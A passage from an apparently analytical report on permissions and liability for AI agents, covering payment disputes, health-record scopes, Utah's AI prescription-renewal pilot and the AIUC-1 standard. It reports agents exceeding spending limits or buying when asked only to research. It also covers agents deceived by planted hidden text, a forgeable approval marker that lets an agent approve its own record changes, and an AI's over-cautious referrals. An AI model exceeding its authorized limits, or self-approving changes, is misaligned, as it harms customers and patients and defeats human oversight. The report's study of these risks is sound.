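In the United States, Regulation E limits a debit card customer's loss from unauthorized transfers, to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. But under the rule's official commentary, a customer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The rule was not written for AI agents. If a court treated the company running the agent like the co-worker, a customer might have to pay for the $219 sneakers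 despite having set a $200 ceiling. A credential provider that refused the payment would then protect the customer from a loss they might not be able to recover by law.

Payments made by manipulated agents are harder to classify. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if a thief obtained the card through fraud. An attacker who plants hidden text may never obtain the card, because the customer's own agent makes the payment.

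Credit cards come under a different US law, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant would probably argue that an agent with the customer's card details had at least apparent authority.

The card networks' own rules provide for chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which usually recovers it from the merchant. Common grounds are that the cardholder did not authorize the payment, that the goods never arrived, or that they did not match the description. Merchants normally bear the cost of fraud in online purchases, but it generally moves to the customer's bank if that bank authenticated the cardholder. A customer whose agent paid $199 for genuine $140 sneakers has no obvious ground for a chargeback.

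Under UK and EU law, the bank must generally refund a card payment that the customer did not consent to, as it must in UK open banking. If the card was lost or stolen, the customer may have to pay up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, and more if the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank has to show that the customer authorized a disputed payment, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. These rules seem to favour the customer in the $219 case more than Regulation E does, because the customer consented only to payments of up to $200.

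Consumer law is more helpful than payment law when an agent makes a poor purchase within its limits. UK and EU customers can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent was careless or deceived. Exceptions include custom-made goods and tickets for events on a specific date. In another of AP2's examples, an agent buys two concert tickets for up to $1,000, and the customer probably could not cancel that purchase.

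The likely outcomes for the sneakers are as follows.

| What happened | US debit card | UK card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $219 and nobody enforced the ceiling | The customer may be liable | The bank probably owes a refund |
| A deceived agent overpaid within the ceiling | The customer bears it, unless the shop accepts a return | The customer bears it, but can usually cancel within 14 days |
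| The sneakers never arrived | The customer can seek a chargeback | The customer can seek a chargeback |

Signed mandates could make some customers worse off in a dispute. Today a customer can deny agreeing to a purchase, and the merchant may have little proof that they did. With a mandate, the merchant can show, for example, that the customer agreed to any price up to $200. Mastercard says Verifiable Intent should reduce several risks for merchants, including increased chargebacks and missing proof of authority. Honest merchants deserve that protection, but it leaves customers with the cost of an agent's bad judgment unless someone else agrees to cover it.

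In April 2026, American Express introduced protection for eligible US cardholders when a registered agent makes an error, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. The protection covers only approved agents on its own network. It gives American Express a financial reason to be careful about which agents it registers, which a shared technical format alone would not do.

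### What UK retailers expect

The same report draws on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk decision-makers at UK online retailers. The Merchant Working Group of The Payments Association, a trade body, commissioned the work. The group's members include retailers such as Frasers Group, but also Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies that would benefit if retailers invested in agent payments.

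The survey asked who should pay if an agent completes a £2,000 purchase after the customer asked it only to research options.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It depends on the circumstances and contracts | 24% |
| Several parties share the cost | 21% |
| The AI vendor or model provider | 18% |
| The payment service provider | 15% |
| The consumer | 13% |
| The merchant | 9% |

With only 100 respondents, the order of the answers means little. The disagreement is more informative because this is about the easiest case a survey could include. The customer never authorized a purchase, yet 13% of retailers would make the customer pay for it. Retailers would presumably disagree even more about overpriced sneakers.

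A merchant that followed AP2 would have to refuse the £2,000 purchase, because the agent would have no signed mandate for it. But an agent that controls a web browser can type saved card details into an ordinary checkout, which doesn't require a mandate. Mandates will not prevent this kind of mistake until merchants can recognize agents and require mandates from them. In the survey, 58% of retailers believed that agents had already bought from them, but only 27% were sure, and the UK has no standard way to tell whether a buyer is an agent.

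Retailers most often cited uncertainty about which standards or protocols to adopt as a barrier to preparing for agents (39%), followed by a lack of regulatory guidance (34%). They face frameworks from four card networks as well as AP2, OpenAI's protocol and others. Still, 41% said they were very confident about liability, including 55% of those with a formal policy on agents and 14% of those without one. Some of this confidence looks premature, because a policy may clarify what a retailer will do but cannot determine what a court or card network will decide.

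The FCA's Mills Review is the main UK process that could bring more certainty. Sheldon Mills began leading the review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services in January 2026, and it was due to report to the FCA's board that summer. It covers the development of AI agents, their effects on firms and consumers, and how regulators should respond. The Payments Association expected the review to consider how senior managers can remain accountable when AI systems carry out transactions, and expected FCA policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

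The Treasury is reconsidering strong customer authentication, the rules under which a bank checks a customer's identity during a payment. The rules are designed for a person who is present to respond, so they fit poorly when an agent buys something while its owner is asleep. The Treasury's response was due in the last quarter of 2026. The CMA has already said that existing consumer law applies to agents, so a retailer cannot avoid its duties by arguing that software made the purchase.

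## SMART on FHIR, standard scopes for health records

In US healthcare, an app can use the same permission request for a patient's laboratory results at almost any hospital. This is possible because of two standards published by HL7, an international body that writes standards for health data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a common format that divides a health record into typed pieces called resources, such as Condition for a diagnosis or Observation for a measurement. SMART adapts OAuth to FHIR records and supplies the shared scope names that order management services lack.

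### How to read a scope

Suppose a patient with diabetes wants an AI agent to watch for new blood sugar results. The agent could request this scope:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

A real request also includes the address of the code list that defines "laboratory". The other parts are as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| patient/ | One patient's record | user/ for any record the signed-in person may open; system/ for software that runs with nobody signed in |
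| Observation | Measurements and simple findings | Another type, such as MedicationRequest for prescriptions, or * for every type |
| .rs | Read and search | c, u and d, for create, update and delete |
| ?category=laboratory | Laboratory results only | Another category, such as vital signs, or no filter |

A developer in a hurry might request `patient/*.rs`, which covers every resource type, or omit the filter and request `patient/Observation.rs`, which covers all of the patient's observations. The three scopes give access to very different amounts of the record.

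| In the patient's record | patient/*.rs | patient/Observation.rs | With the laboratory filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HIV test result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers to a depression questionnaire | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prescriptions | Yes | No | No |
| Psychiatrist's notes | Yes | No | No |

The category filter is useful because few patients would guess that "observations" include their answers about depression. But even the narrowest of these grants lets a blood sugar agent read an HIV test. SMART allows finer filters, such as by the code of a single test, but US certification only requires record systems to support filtering by category, and only for observations and conditions. It doesn't require a date filter either, so the agent may receive twenty years of results, whereas a UK bank can limit a budgeting app to the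 past 12 months of transactions.

For a hospital's own agent, the first word of the scope matters more than the filter. An agent that checks new results overnight for the whole hospital might hold a token with the scope `system/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`. Anyone who stole that token, as thieves stole Drift's, could copy the laboratory results of every patient the agent was cleared to see.

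### How a voluntary standard became a condition of sale

A team at Boston Children's Hospital created and still maintains SMART. The Argonaut Project, a group of record vendors and health systems that works with HL7, helped develop it into something vendors could implement consistently. The federal government then gave vendors a reason to adopt it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 called for access to records through software interfaces, and in 2020 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) added SMART to its certification programme.

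That programme is voluntary, but CMS, the government's health insurance agency, offers financial incentives to health systems that use certified records software. As a result, the vast majority of US record systems are certified, according to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*, and few hospitals would want to buy an uncertified one. Every developer seeking certification for a basic health record system must offer a FHIR interface, as ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* explains. The US government relied on financial incentives, whereas the UK ordered nine banks to share permissions and the card industry used contracts.

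The certification rules now require SMART 2.0.0. Developers could adopt it voluntarily from 2022, and it replaced version 1.0.0 in the rules on 1 January 2026. ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) in effect gave developers until 28 February to finish. The change matters for least privilege because version 1.0.0 had no category filters, so an app could request permission to read either all observations or none.

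In October 2026 ONC cut 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The proposal had kept the FHIR interface criterion, and the final rule makes FHIR the foundation for future requirements (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). ONC expects developers to combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, and wants certified interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions". If they do, more agents would have permission to create or update parts of a record, and a mistake there could mislead the next clinician who opens it.

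### Narrow scopes on offer, and in use

Certification is good evidence that record systems can offer narrow scopes. ONC's test software checks for them, and MITRE's *Inferno Tech Talk Aug 14 2024* (2024) lists another test, which checks whether a user can select them when an app has requested a whole resource type. If the blood sugar agent asks for all observations, the patient should be able to grant only laboratory results. A UK bank customer must accept or reject an app's whole list of permissions, so American patients have more control at this step.

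The federal measures would not show how often patients or developers use that control. ONC's proposal kept only a general measure of how much apps use FHIR. SMART Health IT's *Comments on the HTI-5 Proposed Rule (RIN 0955-AA16)* (2026) objects that such a count cannot distinguish a competitive market from a few dominant connections. It asks ONC to track how many distinct apps connect and whether patients or clinicians use them. Those figures would still not show how much of the record each app requests. Record systems already process every grant, so vendors could report the share that includes a filter. A low share would suggest that the shared vocabulary had made broad requests easier to send without making them narrower.

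Narrow scopes cannot make up for poor security on the server that receives the data. Suppose the blood sugar agent's vendor stores results from many hospitals on one server, which checks that users have signed in but not that the results they request are their own. Any patient with a login could then read every other patient's results, even though each hospital had released them correctly. The laboratory filter would only keep prescriptions and psychiatrists' notes from leaking too.

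### After the record leaves the hospital

A scope controls which data a record system releases, but it cannot specify what the recipient may do with that data. Eugene Vestel, a developer of health data software, considers this the main gap for AI agents. In Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data*, he asks whether an agent may keep a copy, send it to a model provider in another country, let that provider train on it, or act on a diagnosis the agent has inferred. A fuller profile for the blood sugar agent would include rules on such matters, but the hospital could enforce only some of those rules.

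| Entry in the agent's profile | Who can enforce it directly |
|---|---|
| Read laboratory results only | The hospital's record system |
| Change nothing in the record | The hospital's record system |
| Delete results after 30 days | The agent's vendor and any company it shares them with |
| Never pass results to advertisers | The agent's vendor |
| Never train a model on the results | The agent's vendor and its model provider |

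HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. It usually stops applying when a patient sends a record to a consumer app. HIPAA may therefore cover a blood sugar agent if the hospital supplies it, but not if the patient picks the same agent from an app store.

A new HIPAA rule will make that transfer easier. Providers and insurers will have to answer a patient's request for records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension, and won't be able to charge for sending electronic records to a personal health app. The rule defines these as apps that no HIPAA-covered organization or contractor manages, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and organizations have until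 mid-July to comply. Patients have good reason to want easier transfers. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) describes a health technology executive, Kristen Valdes, who has dealt with more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. But records will also move faster to companies that HIPAA does not bind.

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, patients rely on state laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about a breach. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) clarified that sharing health information without the user's authorization counts as a breach, and acknowledged that the agency had never enforced the rule. In 2023 the FTC acted against GoodRx, which offers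 drug discounts, and BetterHelp, which offers online therapy, because both had let health data reach advertising platforms despite telling users they would not. Neither case involved a hospital's FHIR interface, so they are evidence about how health apps behave rather than about SMART.

The possible harm extends to insurance as well as advertising. Vestel points out that US law bars health insurers from charging more for existing conditions but does not bar life, disability or long-term care insurers from considering them. A patient who shares blood sugar results with a careless agent could later pay more for life insurance without learning why.

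UK open banking handles this problem by regulating recipients, who must register with the FCA. An American app developer may have to register an app with each record system, but needs no comparable federal licence to receive health records. *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a bill to extend HIPAA-like rules to health apps and wearable devices passed a Senate committee in the summer of 2026 and went to the full Senate. The bill would do more to address the last three entries in the table than any new scope could.

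### What agents change

An ordinary app can keep a blood sugar result on the patient's phone, but an agent normally sends it to the company that runs the AI model, unless the model runs on the patient's own device. Routine use therefore creates another copy, and the company's terms of service determine whether it may keep that copy or train on it. Vestel notes that these terms often differ sharply between consumer and business accounts. A patient could grant the narrowest available scope and still agree to terms that let the company train on the results.

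Agents may also have trouble getting access at all. ONC had proposed to clarify that "access" and "use" of records include access and use by autonomous AI systems. The SMART team welcomed this but warned that vendors might still demand separate contracts or fees for an agent that uses the same screens and interfaces as a person. Some vendors may want to sell their own agents, so they may fear losing customers to other agents, as UK banks feared losing customers to apps. The SMART team wants an agent acting for a patient to have free access, as the patient does. The proposed definitions were part of ONC's rules against unreasonably withholding records, and the October rule postponed decisions on them.

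Vestel argues that agents also need stricter checks when they write to a record, because a token that can read observations can usually create them too. SMART 2.0.0 partly addresses this, because a system that properly enforces a `.rs` scope would refuse the write. But a scope cannot hold a permitted write until a person approves it. Vestel's open-source program, HealthClaw Guardrails, sits between the agent and the record system and adds this approval step. It also removes names and addresses from what the agent reads and logs each request.

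The program shows how hard it is to build a reliable approval point. For actions such as submitting a form, it requires a single-use credential that the agent's own tools cannot produce. For changes to a clinical record, it still accepts a marker in the request as evidence that a person has confirmed the change, and Vestel acknowledges that the sender could forge this marker. A deceived agent that can set the marker could therefore approve its own change.

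### HL7's AI Transparency guide

*AI Transparency on FHIR*, a standard that HL7 volunteers are drafting, offers two ways to record that AI has influenced a health record. The simpler one attaches a label meaning "Artificial Intelligence asserted" to a piece of data. The fuller one adds a record of the AI system, its version, the prompt it received, and its model card, which describes the model. If a hospital learns that a model misread handwritten doses, it can search for everything that model produced and check those entries first.

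The guide deliberately does not define where AI use is appropriate. John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, explained in Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) that its sole purpose is to make the use of AI visible. This neutrality probably helps adoption, because a hospital that bans AI-written notes and one that encourages them can use the same label. It also means the guide sets no permissions, so an agent could change a diagnosis it should never have touched and still comply fully by labelling the change.

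The guide covers AI that produces or alters health data, so the blood sugar agent, which only reads results, would leave no label. It also gives no guidance on chains of AI systems. Malte Sussdorff, a developer who has implemented the guide at two German medical practices with about ten doctors, had to devise a method for handling such a chain. One AI system turns a doctor's speech into text, and another turns the text into proposed record entries, which the doctor approves. Sussdorff's team saves the text separately with its own history, so a later reviewer can tell which system made an error.

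As of August 2026 the group was still resolving ballot comments and aiming for a first trial-use edition. The largest open question was whether to make the simple label compulsory. Moehrke had come to favour this because software would otherwise have to search for the fuller record every time. HL7 is standardizing a place to put AI model cards, but ONC's October rule ended the federal requirement for vendors to supply them in certified decision support software, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

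A separate draft, for FHIR's next major version (R6), comes closer to a permission profile. It includes a Permission resource that software can use to check whether a rule allows a request. Vestel wants HL7 to extend this work to cover what recipients may keep, pass on, infer or use for training. A common format for those rules would let patients compare agents, but someone would still have to enforce the rules after the data had left the hospital.

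### Who sets the rules for a patient's agent

Hospitals and vendors are writing rules for the agents they deploy. Vestel's sharpest criticism is that patients have no equivalent rules for the agents they use. A hospital decides what its agent may see, who approves its actions and who keeps the log. A patient who uses an agent on the same record accepts whatever the app's developer chose, usually without seeing it. Vestel has an interest in this argument, having built both HealthClaw and a consumer app that runs on it. The criticism also slightly understates what patients can do, since a certified record system should let them narrow an app's scopes.

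That choice applies only when records are released, and only to some agents. In separate comments on medical imaging, SMART Health IT says patients should be able to select detailed scopes, while clinicians expect an app to open without a click under their organization's policies. A patient whose doctor uses an AI agent therefore sees no consent screen for it. This makes sense in an emergency department, where a permission form could delay treatment, but it means the hospital alone sets the rules.

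More settings would not necessarily protect patients. Someone with 40 portals is unlikely to write 40 careful policies, and approval fatigue affects patients as much as office workers. Vestel's consumer app may make better use of their attention. When its agent fills in a form for a new doctor, the patient must confirm each medication and allergy separately, and the agent may never enter "no known allergies" just because the allergy list is empty.

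A shared profile could supply such defaults for everything else, including a laboratory filter, no write access, deletion after a set period and no training on the results. It could start from the code of conduct that the CARIN Alliance, an industry group, already has for apps that patients choose. Patients' representatives would need a real say in these defaults, because an app developer that profits from keeping data has little reason to propose a short deletion period.

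## Utah's permission for an AI to renew prescriptions

Scopes determine what health software may read or change, but not whether it may do a clinician's job. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. In January 2026, Utah announced an exception that allows an AI system made by the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions a clinician has already written.

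Utah made the exception through a regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends a rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, the Office can suspend a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

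### The agreement as a permission profile

The main terms come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. These terms fit under the same headings as the refund agent's profile.

| Part | Term for Doctronic's AI |
|---|---|
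| Identity | Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system; a physician is the named prescriber |
| Data | The patient's answers, a photo of the old label, and pharmacy records |
| Actions | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; no first prescriptions and no changes to treatment |
| Medicines | 192 listed drugs; no controlled substances |
| Limit on frequency | A "limited number" of renewals before the patient must see a clinician |
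| Approval point | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Referral | To a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts, or if the patient or pharmacist asks |
| Logging | A record of every decision; monthly reports to the state on approvals, refusals, agreement with physicians, and complaints |
| Expiry | 12 months; the Office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time |

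Doctronic drafted many of these terms, because the agreement incorporates the company's proposal and safety protocol. The state changed some of them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list of medicines, and several riskier drugs were removed before launch.

The list of drugs is the most precise part of the profile, since a program can check a drug's name against it. It covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, along with birth control and vitamins. The Office's memo describes it as excluding injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. However, the list included the blood thinner apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, and the same memo proposes requiring laboratory results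 for patients who take either one.

Other terms are too vague for a program to enforce. For example, the agreement ties the number of renewals to the accepted standard of care and gives no figure for any drug. Doctronic's own software applies most of the limits, whereas a UK bank independently checks a payment app's requests. The pharmacist is the main outside check, but the agreement does not require pharmacies to reject an AI renewal for a drug that is not on the list.

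### A renewal and a referral

Suppose a patient has taken 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure and has no refills left.

1. The patient opens Doctronic's renewal page, confirms that they are in Utah, enters the drug and chooses a pharmacy. They then upload an ID and a selfie and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).
2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
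3. The patient submits a photo of the old label. Doctronic's software matches the name to the ID and reads the drug and dose.
4. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription.
5. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and recommends a 90-day renewal.
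7. A Utah-licensed physician reviews the recommendation and approves it. In later phases the renewal skips this step.
8. The pharmacist receives the renewal and either dispenses the drug or refers the case to a Doctronic physician.

Suppose Surescripts shows a newer prescription for 20 mg. The old label is genuine, but the AI is not allowed to choose between the two doses, so it must refer the case to a clinician. If the software cannot read the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead.

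A problem is harder to catch when the label and the pharmacy record match. If a patient has lost weight and 10 mg of lisinopril now lowers their blood pressure too far, the AI would learn of this only if the patient mentioned a symptom such as dizziness. The pharmacy publication Drug Topics (2026) carried the objection that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing the drug.

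### From full review to a monthly sample

The agreement widens the AI's authority in three phases. Physicians review every decision in advance for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum for that rate.

A review of 250 patients can easily miss a rare but serious error. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, and each patient requests one renewal. The chance that the first 250 include no such mistake is:

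0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A system with this flaw would therefore get through the first phase with a clean record 78% of the time.

The original rule counted reviews across all drugs, so blood thinners could have moved to the second phase after 250 reviews, most of them for blood pressure tablets. The Office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement's list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group advances.

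Other profiles could benefit from the same change. For example, a retailer could widen its agent's authority one type of refund at a time, because checking 250 refunds for kettles and glasses reveals little about how the agent handles a disputed $240 coffee machine.

### What the state waived, and who is liable

As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement, the Division will not enforce certain rules on licensing, telehealth and professional conduct. The AI may authorize renewals without a licence, and it does not have to keep the patient medical record that telehealth providers must keep. The Division also will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

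This last waiver weakens one of the state's main assurances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who is accountable for it. But the Division has given up its usual means of holding that physician to account for relying on the AI, so the pressure to be careful must come mostly from the courts.

Patients keep every right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the Office or the Division. It is less clear whether a patient would win. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

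Doctronic had tried to limit such claims in its terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld the cap, a patient who paid $4 for a renewal that caused serious bleeding could have recovered at most $200. In May 2026 the Office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now states that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

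The signed agreement has no insurance clause and requires only that Doctronic have adequate financial resources. Under the stricter rule in the Office's FAQ, companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy. Self-insurance would protect patients less, because a startup may not have enough money of its own to pay claims after a serious mistake.

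### Results from the first phase

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would not immediately approve about 65 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22.

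The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. But doctors also disagree with one another, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, notes that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

The AI declined to renew the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could spare patients some delay, but it would change the system partway through its test. The agreement does not require the physician review to restart after a change.

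A more basic weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask the lisinopril patient about dizziness, the physician might also approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The Office has begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports on the pilot's status after about three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

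Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office concluded that safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. The hard stops are more reassuring because security tests are mainly concerned with people who try to misuse the system. People have most reason to trick it into supplying addictive drugs, and a fixed exclusion can still block those if the AI is fooled.

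### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the Division but learned of the pilot only after launch. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without that review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

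The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't address the third, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them.

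The Office's May memo makes the better argument that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. Clinicians covering for a colleague work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists provide emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Patients who can't get a renewal may also go without their medicine, and an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

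The memo also concedes to critics that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and that past test results matter most in long-term illness. The Office nonetheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, without requiring either.

TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a March analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found Doctronic's pre-launch evidence limited. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly concerns new problems, so the study provides little evidence about whether a patient should stay on the same drug for another 90 days.

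The objections changed the terms. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. The Office also proposed that patients on apixaban answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician around day 90, and have a physician's review twice a year after that. Its published summary of contract changes includes the two removals but not these checks. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office. An agreement with one company can change faster than an industry-wide standard such as PCI DSS.

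### Later pilots and a possible baseline

Utah has reused the structure of the Doctronic agreement for other companies but changed the details. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and August AI also has a refill pilot. In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals by allowing Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription for treatments applied to the skin. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the newest pilots could eventually operate without human review.

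| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Review in advance | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each group | One physician, for 250 requests | Two physicians, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
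| Next phase | Review of 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Review of 1,000 requests afterwards, with over 99% agreement | Weekly review afterwards |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents Legion's narrower range of drugs as a specialized alternative to Doctronic's. Legion's AI must also refer a patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The numerical thresholds are a clear improvement, because Doctronic's early agreement rate, whether counted as 91% or 97%, would have missed Legion's 98% threshold. But a threshold means little unless companies measure agreement the same way, so a shared baseline would have to specify how to count second opinions.

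A common template could also cover much of the rest, including a closed list of drugs, a ban on controlled substances, a right for patients and pharmacists to call in a physician, and staged review. This would save work for the Office, which had about 40 new proposals to evaluate when it addressed the medical board. The drug lists would still differ, since they range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs. One long-term option in the state's presentation is a licence modelled on a physician's, with a monitored "digital residency". It would give any company a standing route to permission, replacing separately negotiated terms.

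Other states could copy the template, but each would have to waive its own laws. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Fierce Healthcare notes that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. All of them would also depend on the federal government not intervening. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

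The Doctronic pilot shows that a state and a company can write clinical permissions specific enough for outsiders to criticize, and then revise them. It can't show that another company's AI would be safe under the same terms, because a different system might ask worse questions or miss different drug interactions. It also can't show that the terms themselves made renewals safe, because patients chose to use Doctronic, which the Office acknowledges may bias the results, and the published figures include no comparison with ordinary renewals. Utah now has three companies renewing prescriptions, so it could begin to fill these gaps by having the same independent physicians review samples of renewals from each company and from ordinary clinics.

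## AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

Utah negotiated separate terms with each company whose AI renews prescriptions, but a company needs no such permission to sell a customer service agent. A retailer that wants outside evidence about a refund agent has to rely on private certificates. A vendor that meets AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, receives a certificate and can buy insurance linked to it.

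The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the AIUC-1 standard. Fortune (2025) reported the startup's launch in July 2025, with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has since raised $40 million.

Certified products in customer service include Intercom's Fin, which answers shoppers' questions and can carry out tasks such as refunds, and ElevenLabs' voice agents, which talk to customers by phone. Outside customer service, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). AIUC-1 is therefore a baseline for agents in general, with no separate profile for customer service.

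### 51 requirements in six areas

The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. That text has 51 requirements, not counting two that AIUC has retired. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 in the January version.

| Area | January | July | Example from the July text |
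|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, based on its task and role |
| Security | 9 | 10 | Test the agent against prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | 12 | Prevent answers outside the agent's job, such as healthcare advice |
| Reliability | 4 | 4 | Stop tool calls that exceed the agent's authority |
| Accountability | 15 | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
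| Society | 2 | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

One of the two additions concerns insecure code that agents write. The other concerns leaked credentials and addresses the weakness behind the Drift thefts. Vendors should store customers' OAuth tokens securely, for example by encrypting them and fetching each one only when a tool needs it. This would make theft harder, but an intruder who controls the vendor's cloud environment may be able to fetch the tokens just as the agent does.

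Each requirement contains controls labeled "should" or "may". The "should" controls are in effect mandatory wherever the requirement applies to the product, while the "may" controls are supplements a vendor can choose. Some whole requirements are also optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or stop the agent.

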